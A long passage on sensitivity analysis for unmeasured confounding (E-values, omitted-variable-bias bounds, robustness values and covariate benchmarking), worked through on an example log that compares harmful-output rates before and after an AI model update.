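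VanderWeele and Mathur (2020), in *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, pointed out that 52 of the 69 papers without E-values in the survey's comparison group did not discuss unmeasured confounding at all. This is a fair point about the general standard, but it doesn't show that E-values improved anyone's thinking. VanderWeele and Mathur themselves found it troubling that 33 of the 87 papers reported an E-value for the estimate but not for the interval.

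*State Trends of Cannabis Liberalization as a Causal Driver*, a later study of testicular cancer in the United States, applies the E-value automatically, treating 1.25 as the usual minimum for a putatively causal relationship. An E-value of 1.25 corresponds to a risk ratio of 1.04, so by this standard a 4% fall in harmful outputs would be large enough to count as putatively causal. The paper also expands the name to "Expected Value", but the E stands for "evidence", as Ding, Fang and colleagues (2023) explain in *Sensitivity Analysis for Unmeasured Confounding in Medical Product Development and Evaluation*. VanderWeele and Mathur reply that they never proposed a cut-off, and Kaufman (2020), another commentator on the survey, thinks there shouldn't be one. They are right, but reporting a single number without a scale for judging it encourages people to make one up.

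Ioannidis and colleagues also complained that the E-value is almost a linear function of the estimate and adds no information. It is nearly linear, since for risk ratios (RR) of 2 or more it is within 0.1 of 2 × RR − 0.5. Ding acknowledges in a section title of the textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* that the E-value is just a monotone transformation of the risk ratio. Two logs with the same ratio get the same E-value even if one analysis adjusts for forty covariates and the other for one. Converting the ratio still has some use, because few readers could work out for themselves how strong a confounder must be to halve a rate, but it only changes the units of the evidence.

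The equal-strength convention is easier to defend if authors follow the original advice. Ding and VanderWeele recommended a table covering many pairs of ratios, including extreme ones, and regarded the thresholds for the estimate and interval as the least that authors should report. The table is useful because a confounder's two ratios need not be equal. For topic in the example log, they are 1.5 and 26. Someone who compared only the 26 with the E-value of 3.71 would wrongly conclude that a similar hidden factor could easily explain the remaining fall. It could not, because its T would be only 1.5.

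How common the confounder is also matters. Sander Greenland, another critic, objected that the E-value uses no information about this or about how the confounder relates to covariates already in the analysis. To explain the log's result, a trait with both ratios at 3.71 would have to be present in every conversation before the change and in 27% of them afterwards. If only 20% had it before the change, the same trait would distort the risk ratio by a factor of 1.35 and leave a fall of 37%. To explain the whole fall, a trait this common would need both ratios to be about 8.6. The E-value therefore understates how well the claim holds up when the suspected confounder is uncommon.

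With several confounders, the E-value can make a result look more robust than it is. Suppose there are three independent traits, each with T and H equal to 2. All the earlier conversations have all three traits, and each trait appears in half of the later ones. Their effects multiply, so the combined distortion is 1.33 cubed, or 2.37, which is enough to explain the whole adjusted fall. Ding and VanderWeele's theorem covers this case, because the combination has a T and an H of 8. But an analyst who compared each trait separately with the E-value of 3.71 would dismiss all three.

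VanderWeele and Mathur accept that an E-value means little without a judgement of plausibility. They ask researchers to name likely confounders and compare the E-value with the strength of known ones. They also warn that if three or four important known confounders are missing, the data probably can't give a reasonable estimate. This answers the objection in principle, but the condition is hard to meet. The example log adjusts for one covariate and lacks language, country, account type and any sign of the user's intent. By VanderWeele and Mathur's standard, the developer should record more covariates before relying heavily on an E-value of 3.71.

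### When a confounder can reach the bound

Ding and VanderWeele call their inequality *sharp*, meaning that some confounder with the stated ratios would produce exactly the maximum distortion. Sjölander (2020), in *A note on a sensitivity analysis for unmeasured confounding*, showed that this is not always true and identified a region in which it is. In the derivation's worst case, the new model's harmful-output rate on the earlier conversations would be its recorded rate multiplied by the bounding factor. If the recorded rate is 40% on a difficult test set and the bounding factor is 3, the result is 120%, which is impossible.

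Harmful outputs in ordinary traffic are too rare for this to matter. In the example log, the new model's rate on high-risk topics is 1.21%, so the bounding factor could reach about 80 before the multiplied rate exceeded 100%. Even when outcomes are common, the problem doesn't affect the E-value for the estimate. Peña (2021), in *Simple Yet Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Unmeasured Confounding*, notes that a true effect of zero is attainable when Ding and VanderWeele's bound equals 1. In that case, the multiplied rate is the old model's recorded rate, which cannot exceed 100%. The problem therefore affects only calculations that start from an assumed confounder, where the bound may be looser than necessary. Sjölander has since derived sharp bounds from the same ratios, as Peña (2024) reports in *Simple Yet Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Any Contrast Under Unmeasured Confounding*.

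Peña's own method replaces the ratios with two probabilities, the highest and lowest harmful-output rates for any combination of model and confounder level. It doesn't limit how much more common the confounder was in one period, so the interval always includes no effect and can never support a claim that the training worked. With rates of 0.30% and 0.14% and equal numbers of conversations, the narrowest possible interval for the risk ratio runs from 0.467 to 1. If some conversations could have a rate as high as 1% and others as low as 0.05%, the interval runs from about 0.15 to 3.3. These bounds are sharp, but Ding and VanderWeele's bounds were usually tighter in Peña's simulations.

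### The "inverse confounding" proposal

Porotsky (2026), in *Inverse Confounding Analysis*, proposes counting possible cases instead of assuming the worst one. The analyst supplies the frequencies of the treatment, the confounder and the outcome, along with the risk ratio for each pair of them. These six numbers leave only the share of people who have all three undetermined. Each permitted value of that share gives a complete table of the data, and therefore an adjusted risk ratio. Porotsky reports the percentage of the permitted range in which the adjusted ratio is below 1, meaning the apparent harm has disappeared.

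One of the examples seems to contradict the bounding factor. Women who took antidepressants in pregnancy had 1.41 times the risk of miscarriage. Smoking was 2.06 times as common among them, and smokers had 1.32 times the risk of miscarriage. The bounding factor for the two smoking ratios is 1.14, which is too small to explain a risk ratio of 1.41. Yet Porotsky finds that adjusting for smoking eliminates the association in 26% of the possible configurations.

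The contradiction arises because the figure of 1.32 compares all smokers with all non-smokers, whereas Ding and VanderWeele define the outcome ratio within each treatment group. In Porotsky's illustrative table, the ratio among women taking antidepressants is 14.8, which raises the bounding factor to 1.92. Porotsky acknowledges this. The theorem still holds, and the example shows the risk of taking H from a published overall ratio.

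The 26% is much less convincing. Porotsky's formulas imply that in all of those configurations, smoking raises the risk of miscarriage about sevenfold or more among women taking antidepressants and lowers it by at least a quarter among the others. Few doctors would find that plausible, but the method gives these configurations the same weight as ordinary ones. Porotsky defends equal weighting by arguing that nothing in the six numbers favours one configuration over another, but concedes that the same information cannot test it. The weighting also oddly ranks alcohol below smoking, at only 16%, even though alcohol has much stronger links to both antidepressant use and miscarriage, with ratios of 10.25 and 3.1.

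The method does better on fertility treatment, where Porotsky has the full table for 8,886 cases. Women aged 45 to 50 appeared to succeed 1.42 times as often as those aged 43 to 44, because more of them used donor eggs. Adjusting for the source of the eggs lowers the ratio to 0.76. Without the full table, the method calculates a 97% chance of such a reversal. The highest and lowest adjusted ratios it calculates, here 1.01 and 0.71, don't depend on the weighting. A developer who knows roughly how common a suspected trait is could use that range and ignore the percentage.

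## Bound omitted-variable bias in a regression

The E-value is calculated from a risk ratio, but many log analyses estimate a regression coefficient instead, because regression can adjust for dozens of covariates at once. Textbooks have long given a formula for how much a coefficient changes when a relevant variable is omitted. Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, turned that formula into a practical sensitivity analysis.

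The simplest regression for the example log is a *linear probability model*, which is ordinary least squares with a yes-or-no outcome:

harmful = constant + τ × new model + β × high-risk topic + error

Here "harmful" is 1 if the grader labelled the conversation harmful and 0 otherwise, and "new model" is 1 for conversations after the change. The coefficient τ is the difference in harmful-output rate between the two models within the same topic. The estimate is −0.00182, or 1.8 fewer harmful outputs per 1,000 conversations, with a standard error of 0.00023. Standardising to the later mix of topics gave a reduction of 1.6 per 1,000. The two estimates differ because the regression gives the high-risk topic a weight of 9.6%, while that topic makes up 8% of the later sample.

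Linear probability models can predict negative rates, a well-known flaw. Here, the fitted harmful-output rate for other topics after the change is −0.016%. The coefficient is still a weighted average of the two differences in the log, which is all the sensitivity analysis requires.

### The bias as a product of two associations

Suppose the equation should also have included an unrecorded factor Z, with a coefficient γ:

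harmful = constant + τ × new model + β × high-risk topic + γ × Z + error

To see what leaving it out does, imagine regressing Z on the variables that the log does contain:

Z = constant + δ × new model + ψ × high-risk topic + remainder

Substitute this into the equation above. The remainder is uncorrelated with the recorded variables, so it joins the error term. The new model's coefficient picks up an extra piece:

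estimate without Z = τ + γ × δ

The bias is therefore γ × δ, which Cinelli and Hazlett summarise as the confounder's "impact times its imbalance". The impact γ is the difference in harmful-output rate between conversations with the same topic and model that differ by one unit on Z. The imbalance δ is how much Z differs between the two periods within a topic.

Because the log records topic, we can test the bias formula by leaving topic out of the regression. The estimate is then 0.14% minus 0.40%, or −0.0026. The impact of topic is 0.0195, and its imbalance is 8% minus 12%, or −0.04. Their product is −0.00078, which equals the difference between −0.0026 and the estimate with topic included, −0.00182.

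This version works well when the suspected factor is a yes-or-no trait. It is awkward for a factor like user hostility, which has no natural unit. If the analyst doubles the scale, the imbalance doubles and the impact halves, so neither number means much by itself. It is also hard to apply to several factors acting together.

### The same formula in partial R²

Cinelli and Hazlett remove the units by describing the confounder with two partial R² values. A partial R² is the share of the variation left over by the other variables that a new variable explains. If the recorded variables explain 20% of the variation and adding Z raises this to 28%, the partial R² is 8/80, or 10%. Their two values are:

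- R²_D, the share of the remaining variation in model version that Z explains, given the covariates
- R²_Y, the share of the remaining variation in harmful outputs that Z explains, given the covariates and the model version

A regression slope equals a correlation multiplied by a ratio of standard deviations. Writing both γ and δ in this way makes the units of Z cancel, and the size of the bias becomes:

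|bias| = √(R²_Y × R²_D / (1 − R²_D)) × S

The scale factor S comes from the data and is the standard deviation of the adjusted outcome divided by that of the adjusted treatment. In the example log, it is 0.0515/0.499, or 0.103. The divisor 1 − R²_D appears because γ uses the variation in Z that remains after accounting for model version, while δ uses the variation before that step. Topic explains 1.27% of the variation in harmful outputs and 0.44% of the variation in model version. With these values the formula gives 0.00078, which again confirms the arithmetic.

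The formula gives the size of the bias but not its direction, so a cautious analyst assumes that it favours the training. R²_Y can contribute at most a factor of 1, but the R²_D term grows without limit as R²_D approaches 100%. A system prompt introduced on release day has an R²_D of exactly 100%, so the formula divides by zero and gives no bound. The E-value is more useful here because it still shows that such a change would need an outcome ratio of 2.14 to explain away the result.

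The bias from omitting a variable depends on its association with both the treatment and the outcome. Hosman, Hansen and Holland (2010), in *The Sensitivity of Linear Regression Coefficients' Confidence Limits*, studied whether inserting a heart catheter lengthened the hospital stays of critically ill patients. Blood oxygenation was strongly associated with who got a catheter but explained only 0.07% of the remaining variation in length of stay, and leaving it out raised the estimate from 0.112 to 0.122. A do-not-resuscitate order had a much weaker association with treatment but explained 3.3% of the variation in length of stay, and leaving it out instead raised the estimate to 0.143.

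Hosman and colleagues measured a hidden confounder's link with treatment by a t-value, the coefficient divided by its standard error. Cinelli and Hazlett object that a t-value depends on the sample size. With 100 degrees of freedom (roughly, observations minus fitted coefficients), a t-value of 200 means that a variable explains nearly all the remaining variation in treatment, but with 10 million it means less than 0.5%. This matters for logs, which are often so large that even trivial associations are highly statistically significant.

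With several hidden factors, the two R² values describe all of them together, and the formula gives an upper limit on their joint bias. This limit also covers non-linear effects and interactions. Three unrelated factors that each explain 0.6% of both variables count as one that explains 1.8% of both. An analyst who adds the factors up this way avoids the mistake of dismissing confounders one at a time.

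### What a confounder does to the standard error

An omitted variable changes the uncertainty as well as the estimate. Apart from a negligible correction for degrees of freedom:

new standard error = old standard error × √((1 − R²_Y) / (1 − R²_D))

Adding a covariate to the regression can shrink the standard error by explaining more of the outcome, which removes noise. If the covariate also explains the treatment, less independent variation remains for estimating the effect, and this pushes the standard error up. In the catheter study, including the do-not-resuscitate order lowered the standard error from 0.0264 to 0.0260, while including oxygenation raised it from 0.0255 to 0.0260. In the example log, a factor that explained half the variation in model version would raise the standard error by about 41%.

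### The contour plot and the robustness value

Cinelli and Hazlett display the results as a contour plot, with R²_D on the horizontal axis and R²_Y on the vertical axis. Each line joins the pairs of values that would give the same adjusted estimate. The reported estimate is at the origin, where there is no confounding. The most important line shows where the estimate reaches zero. A companion plot does the same for t-values and shows where the result stops being statistically significant.

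The table gives points along both lines for the example log.

| R²_D (model version) | R²_Y needed to bring the estimate to zero | R²_Y needed to bring the interval limit to zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 31% | 19% |
| 1% | 3.1% | 1.7% |
| 1.75% | 1.75% | 0.98% |
| 5% | 0.59% | 0.33% |
| 10% | 0.28% | 0.15% |
| 50% | 0.031% | 0.013% |

The *robustness value* is the point on the zero line where the two shares are equal. Finding it takes only the t-value and the degrees of freedom, which most published regression tables let a reader work out. For the log:

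f = t / √(degrees of freedom) = 7.87 / 447.2 = 0.0176

robustness value = ½ × (√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²) = 1.75%

Hidden factors can bring the estimate to zero if they explain more than 1.75% of the remaining variation in both variables, but not if they explain less than that of both. This threshold, called the robustness value, is 1.31% for the end of the 95% confidence interval nearer zero. That calculation assumes the conversations are independent, even though the whole release changed at once. A confounder would have to explain 1.09% of the remaining variation in both variables to shrink the fall to 20%, which the safety team regards as too small to matter.

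Cinelli and Hazlett also recommend reporting an *extreme scenario*, in which the confounder explains all the remaining variation in the outcome. To overturn the result, it would then need to explain a share of the treatment variation equal to the partial R² of the treatment with the outcome, which is 0.031% here. A factor that determined exactly which conversations turned harmful would therefore need only a very weak association with model version.

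These numbers look alarming beside the example in Cinelli and Hazlett's paper, which estimates how being injured in attacks on their villages affected people's support for peace in Darfur. The injured were more in favour of peace, with a t-value of 4.18, a robustness value of 13.9% and an extreme-scenario value of 2.2%. The estimate from the log has almost twice the t-value but one-eighth of the robustness value.

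### Why 1.75% looks fragile beside an E-value of 3.71

The two figures describe the same log, but they differ partly because "equal strength" has a different definition in each method. The confounder behind the E-value, present in all of the earlier conversations and 27% of the later ones, would explain about 57% of the remaining variation in model version but only about 0.02% of the variation in harmful outputs. It is therefore near one end of the zero line, far from the robustness value.

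A confounder at the robustness value, by contrast, could be a trait that appears in 7.9% of conversations before the change and 2.1% afterwards, spread evenly across topics. About 3.3% of conversations with the trait would have to be harmful, compared with 0.11% of those without it. In E-value terms, its treatment ratio is 3.7 and its outcome ratio is about 29. Few people would guess from a robustness value of 1.75% that the confounder had to be that strong.

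The rest of the contrast comes from the rarity of the outcome. With a harmful-output rate of 0.27%, most factors can explain very little of the variation, even if they greatly increase the risk. Suppose a factor is present in half of all conversations, and every harmful output occurs in that half. The rates are then 0.54% with the factor and zero without it, which is the largest difference a factor this common could make. Yet it explains only 0.27% of the variation, because 99.46% of conversations with the factor are still harmless, so knowing about it barely helps to predict the outcome of any single conversation.

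For a factor present in a share s of conversations, and an overall harmful-output rate p, the ceiling is:

highest possible R² with the outcome = p × (1 − s) / (s × (1 − p))

The ceiling is about 2.4% for a factor present in 10% of conversations and about 27% for one present in 1%. Only a rare factor that closely tracks the harmful conversations can reach a high value, but a rare factor can't explain much of the variation in model version. For example, a factor that appears in 1% of conversations, all of them before the change, has an R²_D of only about 1%.

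Chance lowers the limit further because language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same conversation can receive a harmful reply on one run and a safe one on the next. No trait of the user or the request can explain that part of the variation, which makes the extreme scenario unrealistic for this kind of outcome. Strezhnev (2026), in *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment*, finds a similar problem when treatment varies only between groups. The standard figures understate robustness there because the confounder can't explain all the variation in the outcome.

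The rarity of harm also limits how large the robustness value can be. Even if the new model had produced no harmful outputs in its 100,000 conversations, the robustness value would have been only 3.8%. Multiplying every harmful count in the log by ten would raise it from 1.75% to 5.8%, and dividing every harmful count by ten would lower it to 0.55%. Neither change would affect the risk ratio or its E-value.

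A robustness value for a rare harm should not be ranked against one for a common harm, or against values published in other fields. Cinelli and Hazlett do not set a threshold, and say that even a value of 15% would be hard to call good news in a poorly controlled study. It is more useful to translate points on the zero line back into shares of traffic and harmful-output rates.

For example, in the table, a factor with an R²_D of 10% needs an R²_Y of 0.28% to explain away the estimate. A factor present in half of all conversations could not reach that R²_Y even if it accounted for all the harm, because its ceiling is just below 0.28%. Cornfield's inequality also rules it out. For a factor that common, an R²_D of 10% means that its share fell from about 66% to 34%, which is a ratio of 1.9, and the inequality requires a ratio of at least 2.14 for this log.

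Hidden confounding could still explain the log's result, and the more worrying candidates are rare, potent factors. For example, users might have tried a jailbreak in 0.4% of conversations before the change, spread evenly across topics, and succeeded 45% of the time. If they stopped using it around the release for unrelated reasons, that alone would remove about 1.8 harmful outputs per 1,000 conversations, which is the whole estimate. Use of the jailbreak would explain about 15% of the variation in harmful outputs but only 0.2% of the variation in model version, so checking only whether a factor explained 1.75% of both would miss it.

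### Machine-learning estimates and text covariates

The log's only covariate is a topic label, but a developer also has the text of each opening message, which a linear equation can't use well. *Long Story Short* (Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues, 2021) extends the omitted-variable formula to estimates from flexible machine-learning models, such as random forests or neural networks.

In the version closest to ordinary regression, one model predicts the outcome from the covariates and another predicts the treatment from them. The analyst splits the data into parts and, for each part, trains both models on the other parts and records their errors on that one. The analyst then regresses the outcome errors on the treatment errors. Testing the models only on conversations they weren't trained on keeps their overfitting out of the estimate.

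The bias then has four factors:

bias = ρ × C_Y × C_D × S

C_Y and C_D replace √R²_Y and √(R²_D / (1 − R²_D)) and measure how much the hidden factors would improve the two predictions. S is again a scale factor from the data. The new term ρ, which ranges from −1 to 1, is the correlation between the errors that the hidden factors cause in the outcome model and those they cause in the treatment model. Chernozhukov and colleagues give an example in which this correlation is zero. A normally distributed factor U affects the outcome directly, but the treatment depends on U². Knowing U would explain all the remaining variation in both the outcome and the treatment, yet omitting it causes no bias because U and U² are uncorrelated. Setting ρ to 1 is the cautious choice.

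Their main example concerns 401(k) plans, which are American workplace pensions. Workers eligible for one had $19,559 more in net financial assets than other workers. After flexible adjustment for income, age and other covariates, the difference was about $9,000, with a robustness value of 5.4% for the interval limit. The team judged that a plausible confounder, the matching contribution that some employers pay, might explain about 4% of the remaining variation in assets and 3% in eligibility. In the worst case, this would lower the estimate by $4,196 and leave the lower confidence limit at $2,497, still above zero. None of the recorded covariates they checked had a ρ above one half, and at that value the limit would be about $4,600.

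A fully flexible version does not assume that the treatment has a single additive effect. This suits the example log, where the absolute fall in harmful outputs is 26 times larger in the high-risk topic. In this version, C_D for a yes-or-no treatment measures a gain in precision (the inverse of the variance) instead of the variation explained.

Averages are also less sensitive to rare cases than the worst-case ratios behind the E-value. Suppose a continuous trait, such as a user's persistence, differs slightly between the two periods. Among extremely persistent users, the before-to-after ratio can be enormous, even if there are hardly any such users. Chernozhukov and colleagues describe a normally distributed confounder for which the largest ratio of treatment odds is infinite, although the confounder accounts for only about 0.25% on their treatment scale.

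With text, the analyst can adjust for far more than a topic label, including fictional framing or a hostile tone that would otherwise be hidden. But text can also reveal the date, because users mention news events, new products and the model's own name, and a good predictor will learn to tell the periods apart from these clues. Adjusting for the clues enlarges S by leaving less variation in the treatment, and it removes little confounding if they are unrelated to harm. If some messages could only have come from one period, there is nothing to compare them with. Rare harms are also a problem, because the theory requires both predictions to improve fast enough as data accumulate, and 540 harmful outputs are not many for a model that takes text as input.

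Even when the log contains the full text, the analysis may not use all of it. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, apply the same kind of bound to a related problem, predicting how well a language model will perform on a different mix of texts. They point out that a model works with a numerical summary of a text, and that whatever the summary leaves out acts as an omitted variable. Facts outside the text, such as who wrote it, do too. If an embedding (a list of numbers that represents a message) doesn't capture a request's fictional framing, that framing remains a hidden confounder, even though any reader could see it. A better embedding can reduce this loss, but it can't recover a user's age or intentions if the message contains no evidence of them.

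Chernozhukov and colleagues also address the ceiling problem in general terms. When an outcome can only lie between 0 and 1, some combinations of confounding strengths are incompatible with the data, and a bound that allows them is wider than it needs to be. They suggest capping the bound at the limits that hold without any assumptions about confounding. This never widens the bound, but those limits, like Peña's, always include zero effect.

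### Software

The *sensemakr* package for R and Stata calculates robustness values and draws the contour plots. It accepts either a fitted regression or the figures from a published table, so outsiders can check a developer's result without the log (Cinelli, Ferwerda and Hazlett, in the tutorial *sensemakr*). The R package index lists version 0.1.6, from July 2024. For the machine-learning extension, Chernozhukov and colleagues provide the R package *dml.sensemakr*, and the *DoubleML* project offers implementations in R and Python. Diegert, Masten and Poirier provide the Stata module *regsensitivity* for a different method, described in *Assessing Omitted Variable Bias when the Controls are Endogenous* (2026). That method measures hidden factors relative to the recorded covariates and allows the two to be correlated.

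## Compare the hidden confounder with covariates that were measured

The example log has a robustness value of 1.75%, and few people can say whether that is large. Basu (2023) notes in *Formal Covariate Benchmarking to Bound Omitted Variable Bias* that such a threshold is of limited use alone because nobody has observed the confounder it describes. *Benchmarking* makes the threshold easier to interpret by comparing the hypothetical confounder with a covariate in the data. For example, an analyst may have good reasons to think that no hidden factor matters more than the topic of the conversation.

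### How the comparison developed

In 2003 the economist Guido Imbens drew contour plots with partial R² on both axes and used measured covariates as reference points. Two years later, in a study of Catholic schools, Joseph Altonji, Todd Elder and Christopher Taber divided the hidden factors' link with treatment by the measured covariates' link. They argued that a ratio of 1 is a natural reference point if the measured covariates are like a random draw from everything that matters. Economists could then write that hidden factors would have to matter, say, three times as much as the measured ones to explain a result.

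Hosman and colleagues introduced the term "benchmarking" in their 2010 study of heart catheters, where they treated each recorded covariate in turn as if it were the hidden one. In 2019 Emily Oster published the version that most economists now use. In her method, the analyst supplies a ratio, δ, and the R² that the outcome regression would have if it included the hidden factors.

Cinelli and Hazlett show that Oster's δ depends on a hidden factor's link with the outcome as well as its link with treatment, so users who read a δ of 1 as "equally important" can be wrong. In their example, δ is 1 even though the hidden factor has half the recorded covariate's effect on both treatment and outcome, and so explains only a quarter as much variation in each.

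In *An Axiomatic Approach to Comparing Sensitivity Parameters*, Diegert, Masten and Poirier (2026) report a further problem. They took a data set with 22 covariates, treated them as the only ones that matter, and calculated several such ratios for every possible choice of which to hide. A sensible ratio should usually be below 1 when three covariates are hidden and above 1 when 19 are. Cinelli and Hazlett's ratio for treatment was below 1 in 99.9% of cases with three hidden and in practically none with 19 hidden. Oster's was below 1 in 29% of cases with three hidden and 50% with 19 hidden, so it moved in the wrong direction. Diegert and colleagues have an interest in promoting their own rival ratio, but they also recommend Cinelli and Hazlett's. Their proof for Cinelli and Hazlett's ratio covers only interchangeable covariates that are weakly correlated.

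### Why dropping a covariate can mislead

The simplest form of benchmarking is to drop a covariate from the regression and see how far the estimate moves. Dropping topic in the example log moves it by 0.00078. A hidden factor as strong as topic would move this log's estimate by roughly the same amount again, removing about 43% of it. But assuming the two changes are equal can be badly wrong for other data.

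Cinelli and Hazlett demonstrate this with a simulation in which the treatment has no effect. A recorded covariate X and a hidden factor Z are independent of each other and affect treatment and outcome in exactly the same way. A regression that includes X but not Z gives an estimate of 0.5, all of it bias. Dropping X too raises the estimate to 0.67. Z accounts for the entire 0.5, but an analyst who judged Z's influence by the 0.17 change from dropping X would conclude that it couldn't. Plotting X's partial R² values on the contour plot leads to a similar mistake and leaves an apparent effect of 0.31.

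There are two reasons for the error. First, X and Z each explain a third of the variation in treatment, but once X is in the regression, Z explains half of what is left. Second, the regression compares units with the same treatment level. Because X and Z both raise treatment, units with the same treatment and a high X tend to have a low Z, which lowers their outcomes and hides part of X's own effect. Statisticians call this distortion *collider bias*, because treatment is a *collider*, a variable that two others affect. In the simulation, X explains only 10% of the remaining variation in the outcome, while Z would explain 33%.

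Both errors grow as the covariate's association with treatment gets stronger. They hardly matter in the example log, where topic explains only 0.44% of the variation in model version. They would matter in a gradual rollout that gave paying customers the new model first, because account type could then explain much of the variation in model version.

### The formal bound

Cinelli and Hazlett correct for both errors. The analyst chooses two multipliers. The first, k_D, is how much of the variation in treatment the hidden factor explains, as a multiple of what the benchmark covariate explains. The second, k_Y, is the same multiple for the outcome, among units with the same treatment. Both hold the other recorded covariates fixed. If r_D and r_Y are the benchmark's own partial R² values, the hidden factor's values are:

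R²_D = k_D × r_D / (1 − r_D)

R²_Y ≤ η² × r_Y / (1 − r_Y)

Here η is √k_Y with an upward correction for collider bias. The analyst then puts these two values into the bias formula for regression. Cinelli and colleagues' *sensemakr* package does the whole calculation.

For a hidden factor exactly as strong as topic, both multipliers are 1. Topic's own values are 0.444% and 1.27%, and η is 1.004, so R²_D is 0.446% and R²_Y is at most 1.30%. The bias is then:

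√(0.0130 × 0.00446 / 0.9955) × 0.103 = 0.00079

This is 43% of the estimate. The table shows what happens when both multipliers rise together.

| Strength relative to topic | R²_D | R²_Y | Share of estimate removed | Harmful outputs still prevented per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45% | 1.3% | 43% | 1.0 |
| 1.5 | 0.67% | 1.9% | 65% | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.89% | 2.6% | 87% | 0.2 |
| 2.3 | 1.03% | 3.0% | 100% | 0 |

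A hidden confounder about 1.7 times as strong as topic would make the confidence interval reach zero. One about 1.4 times as strong would shrink the fall in harmful outputs to 20%, which the safety team regards as too small to matter.

The bias depends roughly on the product of k_D and k_Y, so using a single multiplier for both can miss serious confounders. Any pair whose product is about 5.3 removes the whole estimate. One such confounder is the jailbreak that users tried in 0.4% of conversations before the release and then abandoned. Its link with model version is less than half as strong as topic's, but its link with harm is about 12 times as strong. An analyst who argued only that "nothing is twice as strong as topic" would have to defend that claim separately for each link, and it is hard to defend for harm.

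### The same comparison in risk ratios

Topic has a treatment ratio of 1.5 and an outcome ratio of 26, which give a bounding factor of 1.47. Explaining away the adjusted result would require a factor of 2.14. A hidden factor with the same ratios as topic could therefore raise the log's risk ratio from 0.467 to at most 0.69, which is still a 31% reduction in risk. The upper confidence limit would rise from 0.566 to 0.83, so the interval would still exclude no effect.

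Making the hidden factor more dangerous would not change this conclusion, because the treatment ratio of 1.5 caps the distortion. To change it, the factor would have to differ more between the periods. A factor as dangerous as topic would need to have been at least 2.25 times as common before the release as after it. For topic, that would mean a drop from 12% of traffic to 5.3%, and even this would not be enough, because a factor this uncommon distorts the result less than the bound allows.

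The regression and the risk ratio agree here because the comparison factor is fairly common. For a rare factor, "as strong as topic" means something different on each scale. A trait that appears in 1% of conversations and has the partial R² values in the table's first row would be five times as common before the release as after it, and conversations with the trait would be about 29 times as likely to lead to harm as those without it. The trait's bounding factor is 4.4, apparently more than enough to overturn the result, yet the trait still removes only 43% of the regression estimate. An analyst who reports a benchmark should state the scale and how common the hypothetical factor is.

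Some analysts adjust by weighting conversations instead, giving more weight to those that were unlikely to come from the model that answered them. In the usual sensitivity model for this method, a parameter limits how much knowing the hidden factor could change the odds of treatment. Baitairian, Sebastien and colleagues (2025) review ways to choose that limit in *Calibrating confounding strength in sensitivity models for weighting estimators*. They say most earlier papers describe only some of the available methods, do not apply them, or use the simplest and most flawed ones. One group of methods uses observed covariates. In the example log, the overall odds that a conversation came from the new model are 1, and the odds for a high-risk conversation are 8,000 to 12,000, or 0.67. Topic therefore changes the odds by a factor of 1.5. This factor does not measure the effect on harm, so a covariate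 that shifted sharply but never affected the answers would seem as serious as one that did affect them.

### Choosing a fair benchmark

The choice of covariate can change the result more than any of these refinements. Suppose the log also recorded language, that English fell from 60% of conversations to 59%, and that harmful outputs occurred in 0.29% of English conversations and 0.24% of others. Leaving out language would move the estimate by 0.01 × 0.0005, or 0.000005. A developer could then report that a hidden confounder would have to be more than 350 times as strong as language to explain the fall, even though the data and the estimate are the same as when the multiple was 2.3.

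The catheter study provides a real example. Leaving out the do-not-resuscitate order moved the estimate by 1.2 standard errors, while leaving out bleeding in the upper digestive tract moved it by only a few hundredths of a standard error. If Hosman and colleagues had recorded the bleeding but not the order, their benchmark would have made the study look very well protected against a confounder that mattered. Cinelli and Hazlett call this a moral hazard and want authors to argue that their benchmark is among the strongest predictors of the treatment or the outcome.

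Their study of Darfur is an example of such an argument. They use gender as the benchmark because attackers could see it and singled out women for sexual violence, while the bombing within a village was crude and mostly indiscriminate. A hidden factor three times as strong as gender would leave 32% of the estimated effect, but the result would no longer be statistically significant. This choice of benchmark rests on knowledge of how people came to be harmed, though readers can still dispute it.

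We can't make an equivalent argument about treatment with a before-and-after log, because nobody selected conversations for the new model; which model answered depended only on the date. Topic shifted from 12% to 8%, but another feature of the traffic could easily have shifted more. The argument about harm is better, because we have good reason to think that the subject of a request is one of the main things that determine whether the answer can be harmful.

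Other columns that a developer might log differ in how useful they are:

- *Language* usually changes slowly, so it is a weak benchmark unless the product has just launched in a new country.
- *Account age* is more informative. People who want to misuse a model may open new accounts, and a burst of sign-ups around a release would change the mix quickly.
- *Product surface*, meaning the app, website or programming interface where the conversation took place, can be a strong benchmark, because filters and system prompts often differ between surfaces. But if a surface opened on the day of the release, it has no earlier conversations to compare.
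- *Past violations* probably predict harm better than anything except topic. The developer should count only violations from before the release, since a safer model gives users fewer chances to add to their record.

A covariate can be a misleadingly weak benchmark when it overlaps with another. For example, if a log contains two similar topic classifiers, each has a small partial R² because the other already explains most of the same variation. Cinelli and Hazlett's bound also works for a group of covariates, so the analyst can use both classifiers together. Alternatively, the analyst can compare total R² values, which do not subtract what the other covariates explain. Basu finds that comparisons based on partial R² and total R² can lead to different conclusions, and that those based on total R² were more cautious in the examples examined.

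The number of missing factors matters too. Suppose four uncorrelated factors affect both model version and harm equally strongly, and the log records only one of them. The other three together are three times as strong as the benchmark, which is more than the 2.3 needed here. They could account for the whole estimate if all three favoured the new model, but if one worked in the other direction, the net bias would be only 43% of the estimate. The example log has a single covariate, so there is no good reason to treat a multiple of 1 as the likely upper limit.

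A change made at the same time as the switch in model version explains over 200 times as much of the variation in model version as topic does, so no traffic covariate is a fair benchmark for it.

### Covariates that stand in for something hidden

Topic and past violations matter largely because they are *proxies*, or signs, of what the user wants, which the log can't record. Medical records contain many proxies, such as vital signs that reflect an underlying illness. *A proxy-based approach for unmeasured confounding in electronic health records research* (2025) describes the temptation to adjust for proxies as if they were the confounder. It proposes combining several proxies into summary variables for the hidden factor and adjusting for those. The example log has only one proxy, so some confounding by the user's intent will remain after adjustment.

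*The Role of Measured Covariates in Assessing Sensitivity to Unmeasured Confounding* has a formula for what remains when the covariate equals the hidden factor plus random noise:

bias = γ × noise variance × (slope of treatment on covariate / treatment variance left over)

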